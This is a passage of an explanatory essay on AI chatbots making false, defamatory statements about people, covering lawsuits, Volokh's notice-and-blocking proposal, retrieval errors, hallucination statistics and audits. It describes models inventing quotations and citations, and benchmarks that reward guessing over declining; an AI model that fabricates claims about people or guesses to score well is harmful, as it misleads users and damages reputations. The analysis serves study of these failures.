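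Plaintiffs' lawyers make a similar argument. Google has said that Robby Starbuck deliberately induced the false statements he is suing over. Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* that his lawyer, Krista Baughman, called that "victim blaming". Starbuck's lawyers rely on the warnings he says he gave Google as well as on authorship, and those warnings would matter just as much under Volokh's proposal.

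The weakness of the publisher position is scale. A newspaper chooses whom to write about, while a chatbot answers questions about people nobody at the company has heard of. If the developer had to pay for every damaging error, it would be liable even after taking every known precaution, which is a stricter rule than newspapers face.

### The answer as a research aid

In July 2026, Google's on-screen warning read "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses," according to the Prindle Institute (2026). In the Munich case, Google argued that users know they should not trust AI output blindly. OpenAI tells users in its terms of service to evaluate answers for accuracy and not to treat them as a sole source of truth. In *Walters*, OpenAI also relied on the care it had taken, and its expert described its efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading.

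Volokh pointed out in Reason that a warning cannot work as a contract that waives liability to the person named. Marlowe has not agreed to the terms, even if users have. A warning can still matter if it changes what readers believe.

Google also argues that Starbuck provoked the statements himself. Dataconomy's *Google says Robby Starbuck induced AI hallucinations in defamation case* (2025) reports that the company's filing attributes the output about him to his "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations" and objects that he did not supply the exact prompts. This is a fair objection to someone who badgers a chatbot into accusing him, since the result is little evidence of what other people see. It is much weaker when the statement appears in response to an ordinary search, as Keene alleges. Starbuck says that two people approached him about things Google's AI had told them. Google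 assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, according to Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, and has not claimed otherwise.

Clay Calvert approves of OpenAI's win in *Walters*, but his argument does not support a general immunity for developers. In AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), he favors the result because it rewards companies for warning users and working to reduce errors. He would also leave a newspaper that prints a chatbot's false claim more exposed to liability than the chatbot's developer, so that journalists have a reason to verify. That puts part of the responsibility on a reader who repeats the claim, but it does not address a reader who believes the claim and quietly decides not to hire someone. Calvert's argument also relies on OpenAI having taken reasonable care, so it gives little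 support to a developer that has not.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes a widely read blog on internet law, was scathing about the same suit, mainly because Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages. But his post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* draws only limited lessons from so weak a case. Goldman notes that if warnings are enough to defeat liability, this type of lawsuit is pointless. He is also uneasy about judging OpenAI by industry standards, because OpenAI more or less sets them and smaller companies may be unable to meet them.

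Volokh gives the fullest statement of the research-aid position, though he rejects it. In *The First Stab Theory*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he compares an AI answer to a tip to the police. The law protects people who report a suspicion in good faith, even a mistaken one, because the police will investigate before acting. On this view, an AI answer could similarly be a tentative first step that the user is responsible for investigating.

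Volokh replies that many users will stop at the first step. He imagines a search that produces a fake quotation saying a doctor committed malpractice. A prospective patient has little reason to check it, because he can easily choose another doctor, but if enough patients do the same, the practice could be ruined. The legal privileges also come with safeguards that chatbots lack, such as penalties for deliberate lies and a hearing where the accused can respond. He expects the problem to grow as AI becomes more reliable, since people will then check less.

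Even so, he predicts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* that liability would lead companies afraid of juries and legal fees to restrict answers that name real people, even when the answers are accurate. A system that cannot reliably tell a private person from a senator might also soften its answers about both. OpenAI could afford lawyers and insurance, but a new competitor might not be able to.

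In Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025), Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a free-speech researcher at Vanderbilt University, says heavy restrictions would narrow the range of perspectives people can get from chatbots. The James Madison Institute (2025), a think tank, warns against liability that works like censorship in advance. It suggests that model providers resemble the services Section 230 protects, but accepts that defamation law still matters. How much information would disappear depends on the remedy. Readers lose almost nothing if a chatbot blocks one false sentence about Marlowe, but if it refuses to discuss her at all, they also can't learn about the shelter fire from it.

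### Volokh's proposal: notice and blocking

Volokh became interested in the question when ChatGPT told him that a public figure he calls R.R. had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and backed this up with an invented Reuters quotation, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. His article "Large Libel Models?" (2023) argues that a developer will rarely know in advance that its system is going to defame a particular person, but that a complaint changes this. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* sets out how a duty would work:

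1. R.R. tells the company that the quotations do not appear in the publications named and that no record of a federal prosecution exists.
2. An employee checks, which in a case like this should take only a couple of searches.
3. The company adds the false assertion to a table. Separate software compares the model's answers with the table and removes matches before users see them, so nobody has to retrain the model.
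4. If the company fails to act fairly promptly and the statement keeps appearing, it is now acting with actual malice, so even a public figure could win.

A company that ignored R.R. could be liable for knowing defamation, while one that made a reasonable effort to block the false statement would not be, even if a reworded version got through. Volokh admits that a filter would miss some variants and block some innocent sentences. He is less worried about users who deliberately get around it, because they would probably realise that the result was unreliable. He thinks a company that says filtering is impossible should have to prove it, given what it claims its models can do.

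As an exception to the proposal, Volokh is inclined not to make the company investigate when its system accurately passes on an allegation from a credible source and the subject disputes it. Marlowe could therefore get the invented prison sentence blocked, but probably not an accurate report of the treasurer's lawsuit.

Sergii Grybniak's suits against Google and X fall between these examples. Grok allegedly generated a statement that he had committed securities fraud, attributed to both the SEC and a federal court ruling. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) explains that he settled the SEC's fraud charge without admitting or denying it, and that no court found he had committed fraud. The accusation therefore seems correctly attributed to the SEC but not to a court. An employee could establish this only by reading the court documents, which takes much more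 work than searching for a fake quotation.

A more serious objection is that companies may block too much. Volokh himself describes this problem when he explains why Congress passed Section 230. A platform that risks liability after a complaint will usually find it cheaper to delete the material than to investigate, which lets litigious people and organisations get criticism removed. An AI company would have the same incentive, and there would be no author to protest when it removed a true but unwelcome sentence from its answers. The exception for genuine disputes helps, but the company still has to decide whether a dispute is genuine and may be sued if it guesses wrong.

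Notice also comes too late for anyone the first answer has already harmed, and people who never learn what a chatbot says about them cannot complain. Volokh's second argument partly addresses this problem.

### Negligent design

Volokh argues that a developer can also be negligent in how it designs a system, even before anyone has complained, which may be enough for a private person to win a defamation suit. The test, which he borrows from product law, is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm. His main example is a check that any quotation in an answer exists in the training data or online. If that proved impractical, the system could stop using quotation marks except in fiction, because readers take them to mean that the words are real.

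The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* suggests a third possibility, having the system recheck any answer that seems to accuse someone of misconduct. When Volokh asked ChatGPT for law professors convicted of crimes, the answer included one who had supposedly faced plagiarism allegations. He asked for details, and ChatGPT apologised and replied that there had been none. He reasons that if a follow-up question can expose the error, the system might run that check before giving its first answer. He also notes that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discussed many kinds of harmful output but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. If OpenAI did not consider the risk of defamation, it will find it harder to show that it handled that risk reasonably.

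Volokh says some of these claims would fail because the alternative design would not work or would spoil useful features. He is less certain about negligence than about notice, and calls it a "hard call". A reporter can take extra care over one story about a private person, but a developer may not be able to do that for individual answers. In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Volokh reports that Goldberg, a Harvard tort scholar, finds most of the analysis persuasive but considers the outlook less grim than Volokh does.

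Volokh largely kept to the proposal in a 2025 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Volokh, 2025). He said he was seeing far fewer invented quotations, though ChatGPT had recently answered a legal question correctly and cited the right case, then added a quotation that was not in it. He described chatbots that refuse to discuss certain names as a crude first version of the filter he had in mind. He also opposed a new immunity modelled on Section 230. Under that law, victims can still sue the original author, but an immunity for AI developers might leave them with nobody to sue. He noted that lawmakers who want to protect innovation could instead cap damages, as they have for medical malpractice and nuclear accidents.

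### Where the analogies break down

People who want developers to answer as publishers naturally compare them to newspapers. Volokh argued in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) that AI output probably has much the same constitutional protection as human writing, with the same exception for defamation. He compares a complaint to a developer with a call from the subject of a story telling the reporter that it is wrong. A reporter who ignores the call and publishes anyway risks a finding of actual malice. But the reporter has read the story, whereas nobody at an AI company reads an answer before it goes out. Volokh therefore also compares developers to bookshops, which can be liable if they keep selling a book after learning that it is libellous. This comparison is imperfect too, because a shop can remove a book permanently, but a model may later repeat the same accusation in different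 words.

The comparison with a search engine favours developers. It works reasonably well when an answer repeats one page accurately and names it, but fails when the system combines pages. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace expert, says Microsoft's AI merged him with a similarly named man convicted of levying war against the United States. Each man has a Wikipedia entry, and an ordinary list of results would have shown them as separate links. Volokh calls this "gold in, garbage out", because the system produced a false statement from accurate sources.

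An encyclopedia also condenses many sources into a short account of a person. But everyone who opens a Wikipedia article on the same day sees the same text, so Marlowe can read it, object to a sentence and know that a correction will reach later readers. A chatbot writes a new answer each time. A Wikipedia sentence can also be traced to an editor, while a chatbot's false sentence may have no human author.

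Product law already covers machines that hurt people without anyone intending it, and it protects bystanders. Volokh's example is a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car who, like a person defamed by a chatbot, has accepted no terms of service. Strict liability, under which the maker of a defective product pays whether or not it was careless, is harder to apply. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* explains that plaintiffs have tried this theory against AI developers over bad medical and legal advice. Courts, however, have typically regarded software as a service, not a product, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Defamation law also generally requires some fault. In addition, a sentence does harm through its meaning. A true report that Marlowe had been in prison would hurt her reputation as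 badly as a false one, so the injury does not show that the statement was defective. Volokh's negligence argument avoids much of this difficulty because it takes only the design test from product law.

### Five questions that divide the positions

1. Where do errors arise? If they come mostly from source pages, complaints should go first to the people who wrote those pages. If the system invents them or merges two people, only the developer can fix the cause.
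2. What does restating do to a disputed claim? Volokh would protect an accurate report of an allegation, but that protection is worth little if chatbots tend to turn "accused of" into "did".
3. Do readers believe the answer? The research-aid defence needs readers who notice the warnings and check the links. Volokh's doctor loses patients because they do neither.
4. Whose statement is it? Bhardwaj considers a summary the company's own words, while the James Madison Institute thinks that the company more closely resembles a service carrying other people's.
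5. What did the developer know? This matters most under Volokh's notice proposal. It matters less to his argument about negligent design, which asks what a careful developer would have done before the first complaint.

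## How false statements get into an answer

A false statement can enter an AI answer at several stages. Suppose someone types "Has Edda Marlowe been to prison?" into an AI search tool. Marlowe is little known, so the web has only a few pages about her, including her charity's website, two newspaper reports on the shelter fire and one on the treasurer's lawsuit. It also has court reports about another Edda Marlowe, a bookkeeper in a different city who served two years for fraud. Products vary and companies publish few details, but most handle such a question in roughly the same order.

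### One question, from search to citation

Software, often a language model, first turns the question into one or more search queries. This is necessary when the question depends on earlier conversation, since "Has she been to prison?" doesn't identify the person. For Marlowe, the queries might be "Edda Marlowe prison" and "Edda Marlowe conviction". Neither includes "Northfold Relief", and both match the bookkeeper's pages much better than the director's because the bookkeeper is the one who served a prison sentence.

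The search system then looks for matches in an index, a store of text it collected from the web earlier. It may match words, or compare numerical representations of meaning so that "jailed" can match "prison". It ranks the results by relevance and by signs of quality such as links from other sites. None of these steps tests whether a statement is true. The indexed text may also be older than the live page, so it might lack a correction that the newspaper made last week.

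Even when a search system's copy of a page is up to date, the page itself can be old. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which journalists from public broadcasters checked AI answers about the news, Microsoft's Copilot used a 2006 BBC article to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Search systems also find republished copies. When Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested search tools for Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article, although *USA Today* blocks the program that collects pages for ChatGPT. Such a copy may stay wrong after the newspaper corrects the original, as copies of the Seigenthaler hoax did for weeks.

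Next, the system usually cuts the pages into passages, often of a few hundred words, and keeps those that best match the query. This gives the model less to process, but the system can leave out a passage that contains an important qualification. For example, the report on the treasurer's lawsuit might give his accusation in its second paragraph and Marlowe's denial in its ninth. A passage about the bookkeeper's trial that begins "She served two years" may lack the age, job and city needed to tell which Marlowe it describes.

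The model then writes the answer, and it can make mistakes even when it has good passages. The EBU's journalists found that ChatGPT had attributed a remark by Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the cited source named the right speaker. When they asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on a Georgian broadcaster's site and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. An answer about Marlowe could make the same mistake in her favour by treating a lack of coverage as proof of a clean record.

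Finally, the product attaches citations. In some designs the model writes citation markers in the text, and in others separate software matches the finished sentences to pages. Either method can link to a page that doesn't contain the claim. In May 2025 ChatGPT answered that Pope Francis, who had died in April, was the current pope, and cited the unrelated Wikipedia article on the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Yle's journalists called such references "ceremonial citations". If the model writes the web addresses itself, it predicts them like any other text, and the pages may not exist. When the Tow Center put 200 requests to xAI's Grok 3, 154 of its citations led to error pages.

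For Marlowe, all this might produce the sentence "Edda Marlowe, the director of Northfold Relief, served two years in prison for fraud", with links to the charity's website and to a court report about the bookkeeper. Both pages are accurate and the false statement comes only from combining them, so neither publisher has anything to correct.

### Facts that appear once in the training data

If the tool answers from recall instead, its errors have to be explained by its training. Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues (2025), three of the four from OpenAI, give a statistical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

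Birthdays suit the argument because they follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from patterns across millions of words, but almost nothing about a person predicts their date of birth, so the model can give the right date only if it was in the training text or by luck. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will encounter a birthday that was not in its training text, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations in a sample that occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to keep finding new ones.

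Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. The method then predicts that about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. Writers usually state a birthday or leave it out, and seldom say that they don't know it, so pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches the model to give a date for these people too. Only one of the 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of these guesses are wrong.

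In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. That share only indicates how many errors to expect. The model may have memorised many of the facts that appear once, and its errors are mainly about people whose birthdays were not in the data.

The formal version includes some corrections. With at least 99% probability,

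error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the probabilities the model assigns to statements and how often those statements are true. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small. For birthdays *m* is 364, and with a billion examples the second and third terms are each about half a percentage point. A share of 20% therefore implies an error rate of at least about 19% in a well-calibrated model. With only a million examples, the third term alone is nearly 12 points, which makes the bound much weaker.

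The birthday result is a special case of a broader one that links producing true statements to recognising them. Kalai and colleagues imagine an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and count a statement as accepted if the model gives it more than a certain probability. After corrections like those above, the model's rate of false output is at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify these statements. Anything that makes statements hard to classify, such as missing knowledge or a model poorly suited to the task, also tends to make the model produce false ones.

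For someone like Marlowe, the birthday result applies best to open questions, such as where she was born or who first employed her. The answers are almost as arbitrary as a birthday, and few documents mention them. "Has she been to prison?" has only one wrong answer, so *m* is 1, the second term is 2, and the bound gives no information. "What was she convicted of?" is more dangerous, because there are many possible crimes and the right answer is that she has no convictions. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text has many, and models can reproduce them, so actual error rates may be higher.

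Kalai and Santosh Vempala made an earlier version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions or the option of declining to answer. One form of their bound is uninformative when the training text is large enough. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a further assumption, about the probabilities of different facts, removes this dependence on size. Under that assumption, collecting more text does not by itself solve the problem, because the error rate is roughly the probability of meeting a fact that the text never covered. More text can still help by covering more people, but people may never write much about Marlowe.

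These causes don't make false answers inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions correctly and respond "I don't know" to everything else. Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to get them to decline when they lack an answer.

### Why grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models work against this further training. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any chance of being right makes guessing score higher on average than declining. A model with a 5% chance of naming Marlowe's birthplace correctly averages 0.05 points by guessing and zero by declining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for admitting uncertainty,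 but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a fabrication.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold, *t*. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, but a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. At 0.75 the formula gives 3, though the paper prints 2.

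Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about Marlowe's birthplace. Guessing would gain it 0.6 points on average under ordinary grading but lose it 0.6 points on average with a threshold of 0.75, so it would do better to decline. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions because no single model can be best at every level of caution if the test doesn't specify one. They also want the rule in the mainstream tests that companies compete on, since a few specialised tests for fabrication would not outweigh them.

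They accept that the penalty for a mistake would ideally reflect its real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem and the people using the system. This is a large gap for answers about people, because a model would lose as many points for giving a wrong birthplace as for falsely saying that someone was convicted of fraud.

Models can differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI wrote. gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions, while the older o4-mini declined to answer only 1%. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy, the measure most rankings use, but gave far more wrong answers.

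### Familiar names

In 2025 Anthropic published research that traced some of the internal steps by which its Claude models produce answers. Part of the research examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to answer a question or decline. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to recognisable concepts. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that they found the model declined unfamiliar questions by default. Other features, active for well-known names, suppress that default. This works well for a name like "Michael Jordan", because the model has learned plenty of facts to answer with.

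But a model can recognize a name without having learned the particular fact in the question. A review of Anthropic's technical paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as an example. His name is familiar enough to switch off the model's tendency to decline, so if it lacks the requested information, it produces something plausible instead.

Other researchers have found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that Ferrando and colleagues intervened on these features directly, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. They tested only English, and both models are now old and fairly small, so it is unclear how closely the mechanism in current models resembles this one.

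If it does carry over, the people most at risk may be those with a little public exposure. The model has learned many facts about a celebrity, and a complete stranger's name should leave the default in place. Marlowe has been in the newspapers a few times, which might be enough to make her name seem familiar but not enough for the model to have learned much about her. Her name might also seem familiar only because of the bookkeeper.

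### Why systems confuse people

A language model receives the names of both Edda Marlowes as the same string of characters. It has nothing like an identity number to tell them apart, so it must rely on the surrounding words, and a short question about a little-known person contains few of these. If much more has been written about one of them, facts about her are likely to dominate the answer. Search engines have the same difficulty, though large ones keep records that distinguish some well-known people from their namesakes. If Jeffery Battle's allegations against Microsoft are correct, two people can be confused even when each has a Wikipedia article.

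A model can also conflate people with different names who appear in the same story. Witnesses, detectives, lawyers, reporters and victims all appear in stories about crimes they did not commit, often within a few words of "fraud" or "murder". In "Marlowe testified that the treasurer had stolen the money", only the grammar shows which of them is the thief. A model given that sentence will usually read it correctly. Recall is less reliable, because training may leave a strong association between Marlowe, theft and a trial but only a weak record of her role. The model may then describe Marlowe as the defendant, because sentences about a named person and a trial are most often about defendants.

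Retrieval can produce the same mistake if the passage given to the model starts after the article has explained who everyone is. Keene's alleged life sentence may be an example. This explanation is consistent with how these systems work, but the audits below did not count conflation separately, so they cannot show how common it is.

### What the audits measured

Three audits have checked the answers or citations of AI search tools in some detail. The most recent is the *New York Times* analysis mentioned earlier, which was done at the newspaper's request by Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models.

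| Audit | Tests run | Material | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | February 2025 | 1,600 requests to identify a news article from an excerpt | More than 60% wrong, from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3 |
| EBU | May–June 2025 | 2,709 answers to news questions | Significant problems with accuracy in 20% and with sourcing in 31% |
| Oumi | Late 2025 and early 2026 | AI Overviews for SimpleQA questions | With Gemini 3, 91% correct, and 39% both correct and fully supported |

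AI companies have replaced the models covered by the Tow Center's test. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Copilot, unlike the other tools, declined more requests than it answered.

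They acknowledged that people do not normally use the tools this way, and that each request was run only once, so a repeat might give different answers. Some publishers had also blocked the tools from collecting their pages, which might excuse failing to find an article but not naming the wrong one. The test is most useful as evidence that the tools guessed about sources. It did not examine whether the tools' statements about people were true.

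The EBU study used ordinary questions and covered many more languages. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated the answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Direct quotations were a particular weakness. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had significant errors in them. Asked about a strike in Birmingham, Perplexity altered one quotation and apparently invented others from a union and the city council.

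All four assistants had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, in 18% to 22% of answers. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of answers, while none of the others had them in more than 24%. The broadcasters had begun each question with a request to use their own material where possible, and the EBU suspected that Gemini was responding by writing "according to" a broadcaster without linking to it. The request may have caused some of the false attributions that the study counted. The broadcasters also have an interest in the findings, since AI tools use their journalism and at least one of them is suing OpenAI.

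A few of the questions were about prominent people. Of the answers to "Where is Elon Musk from?", 14% had a significant problem other than sourcing, as did 40% of the answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Almost everyone in the common questions was famous, so the study provides little evidence about someone like Marlowe. The assistants seemed to be improving. In the BBC's own ratings, which used smaller samples, 51% of answers generated in December 2024 had significant problems, compared with 37% about six months later.

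Oumi's analysis is the only one of the three that covers AI Overviews. Oumi ran SimpleQA questions through Google Search and copied the Overviews and their sources. One AI model then judged whether each answer was right, and another judged whether the cited text supported every claim. The Decoder puts the total at 4,326 searches and reports that accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the links also rose, from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable fell from about 54% to about 40%.

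The *Times* article, which beSpacific reproduces, calls an answer "ungrounded" if the linked websites did not completely support it, so one small detail can make a long Overview ungrounded. Of the individual claims, 67% had support in the cited sources. Oumi describes the remaining third as hallucinated, which goes too far. Oumi could not see what Google had given Gemini, and it checked only the text fragments that the links pointed to. An unsupported claim might have come from elsewhere on the same page, from a page that the Overview did not cite, or from Gemini's training, and it might be true.

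Google said the study had "serious holes". It argued that SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and does not represent what people search for, and said it prefers its own corrected version. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on the two versions. That addresses the wrong answers, but the corrected version uses the same kind of difficult questions, so it may be no closer to what people search for. People also checked the AI judges on only small samples, one of which contained 25 accurate Overviews. The 91% figure measures only whether the Overview answered the question correctly. If someone asked for Marlowe's birthplace and the Overview gave the right town but added a false claim about a prison sentence, Oumi would count the answer as correct.

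### Questions about people without a search

Figures on false statements about people are scarce and mostly old. OpenAI once reported results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. According to Techzine, GPT-4.5 had a fabrication rate of 19% on it in February 2025. Techzine also reports OpenAI's explanation that its later o3 model generally made more claims, and therefore more correct and more incorrect ones.

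OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default in ChatGPT, on three sets of difficult prompts. One set consists of conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes, another of medical, legal and financial questions, and the third of conversations that depend heavily on facts. The reduction is large for a single change of model, but none of the sets is specifically about people, and OpenAI warns that the results do not show how often errors occur in normal use.

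Some recent tests of general knowledge penalise guessing, much as Kalai and colleagues proposed. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent tester, gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, which is the confidence rule with a threshold of 0.5. It also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions the model got wrong or declined.

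In Artificial Analysis's current results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, answering 79% of questions correctly, while two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model with a 4% rate that got 60% of questions right would give false answers to 1.6% of all questions. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the next lowest rate, 8%, presumably because it declines to answer most questions.

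More capable models do not always decline to answer more often. Anthropic reports that without a search, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score. On an earlier set of questions written to be difficult, Claude Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and was unsure about 12.9%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which leaves 27% wrong.

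These results are mildly encouraging for Marlowe. Some models can now decline nearly every time they lack an answer, at least on short questions with a single right answer. A request for her life story is harder, because the model can get most of it right and still include one false sentence.

### Separating inherited errors from added ones

To trace an error, an auditor has to know whether a statement is false and whether the material given to the model contained it. If a false statement was in the material, the error came from there; otherwise, the system added it. None of the three audits published both findings for individual statements.

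The Tow Center came closest to isolating added errors, those a tool makes itself rather than copies from a source. Its excerpts were genuine, so when a tool named the wrong publisher, the mistake was usually the tool's own, except when it had found a republished copy. The EBU's journalists saw some errors that came from outdated sources and others that came from misreading current ones, but did not count them separately. Their figure for sourcing problems can't be used to estimate the rate of added errors, because Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but was about as accurate as the others.

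Oumi collected most of the data needed for such a count. It found that 91% of the Overviews answered the question correctly and 39% were both correct and fully supported by the cited text, so about half were correct but included something the text did not support. The other 9% answered wrongly. Some of those may have faithfully repeated a mistaken page, but Oumi's account does not give the number.

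Errors in recall are even harder to sort into the system's own and those inherited from its training data, because what looks like the system's own error may come from a web page that nobody can now identify. The contradictions that Semnani and colleagues found in Wikipedia confirm that it contains errors a system could inherit, but not how many of them reach an answer.

The audits show that chatbots add errors of their own, including invented quotations, links to pages that never existed and remarks attributed to the wrong speaker. They do not support an estimate of what share of false statements about people chatbots inherit from their sources. That share probably differs between a senator with a long Wikipedia article and a charity director mentioned on four web pages.

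A single disputed answer is much easier to investigate. Marlowe can open the cited pages, look for the prison sentence and check archived copies from the day of the answer. If none of them contains it, the claim did not come from the cited pages, but she still could not tell whether the system had confused her with the bookkeeper, used a page it did not cite or made the claim up. To find out, she would need the developer's record of the passages the model received, if the developer kept one.

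## What happens to disputed claims and labels when a chatbot restates them

Sometimes Edda Marlowe would open the source page for a damaging answer and find the claim there. The page might name her accuser and add that she denied everything, while the chatbot gives only the accusation. The chatbot can do this just by shortening a careful sentence, as users often want, without fabrication or conflation.

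### One paragraph and three summaries

Suppose an encyclopedia article on Marlowe contains this invented paragraph:

> In March 2022 the charity's former treasurer sued Marlowe, accusing her of falsifying its accounts. She denied it, and he withdrew the suit in June 2024. The Tolland Project, a campaign group, listed Northfold Relief as an extremist organisation in 2021 because of two speakers at its annual conference. Northfold replied that neither spoke for the charity, and the Project removed the listing in 2023.

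A chatbot might shorten it in any of these ways:

1. "Northfold's former treasurer sued Marlowe in 2022, accusing her of falsifying its accounts. She denied it, and he later withdrew the suit. The Tolland Project listed Northfold as extremist from 2021 to 2023 because of two conference speakers."
2. "Marlowe faces accusations of falsifying Northfold's accounts, which she denies. Critics call the charity extremist."
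3. "Marlowe falsified the accounts of Northfold Relief, an extremist charity."

| In the article | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treasurer made the accusation | Kept | Accuser dropped | Accusation becomes fact |
| Marlowe denied it | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| He sued in March 2022 | Year kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| He withdrew the suit in June 2024 | Kept without the date | Dropped | Dropped |
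| The Tolland Project applied the label | Kept | Becomes "critics" | Label becomes description |
| The reason was two speakers | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Northfold's reply | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| The Project removed the listing in 2023 | Year kept | Dropped | Dropped |

Anyone who compared the third summary with the article would see the error. The problems in the second are harder to notice because it looks careful, including a denial and hinting that the label is somebody's opinion. But its present tense makes a lawsuit that ended in 2024 sound ongoing, and it refers to one campaign group as "critics". A reader who doesn't know about the two speakers also can't judge whether the label was reasonable.

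The end of a dispute is especially easy for a chatbot to miss, because articles often put it in a later sentence or section, which a search system may not pass on to the model. A newspaper that reported the lawsuit in 2022 may also never have reported its withdrawal. Acquittals and retractions can be missed for the same reasons.

### How often the attribution disappears

Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, had small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic summarise about 2,000 English-language news articles. The two models that had not written a given summary then compared it with the original article. Among other changes, they looked for "claim laundering", in which a summary drops an attribution such as "police said" and states the claim as fact.

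The three judge models found claim laundering in an average of 44.9% of summaries. Their rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24.5 percentage points, so the average depends heavily on which models do the judging. The researchers checked only 50 disputed judgments themselves, too few to show which judge was most accurate. The summaries averaged about 300 words, so a lack of space is unlikely to explain all the missing attributions.

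The summaries were more accurate about who did what. The judges rarely found that a summary had left out the person responsible for a harmful act (1.4%), and never found that one had swapped perpetrator and victim. A model given the whole article may therefore be much less likely to misidentify a witness as a defendant than one relying on recall or a fragment.

When Park and colleagues instead asked for stories told from a particular person's viewpoint, these distortions became several times more common. About two thirds of the distortions with a clear direction made the perpetrator look less responsible, so retelling does not always hurt the accused. Checking the stories for contradictions missed many of the distortions. Of 1,445 stories about events such as crimes and disasters, 562 contradicted nothing in the article, but at least one judge found a distortion of responsibility in 34% of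 those. Only 27 stories had a distortion that both judges agreed on.

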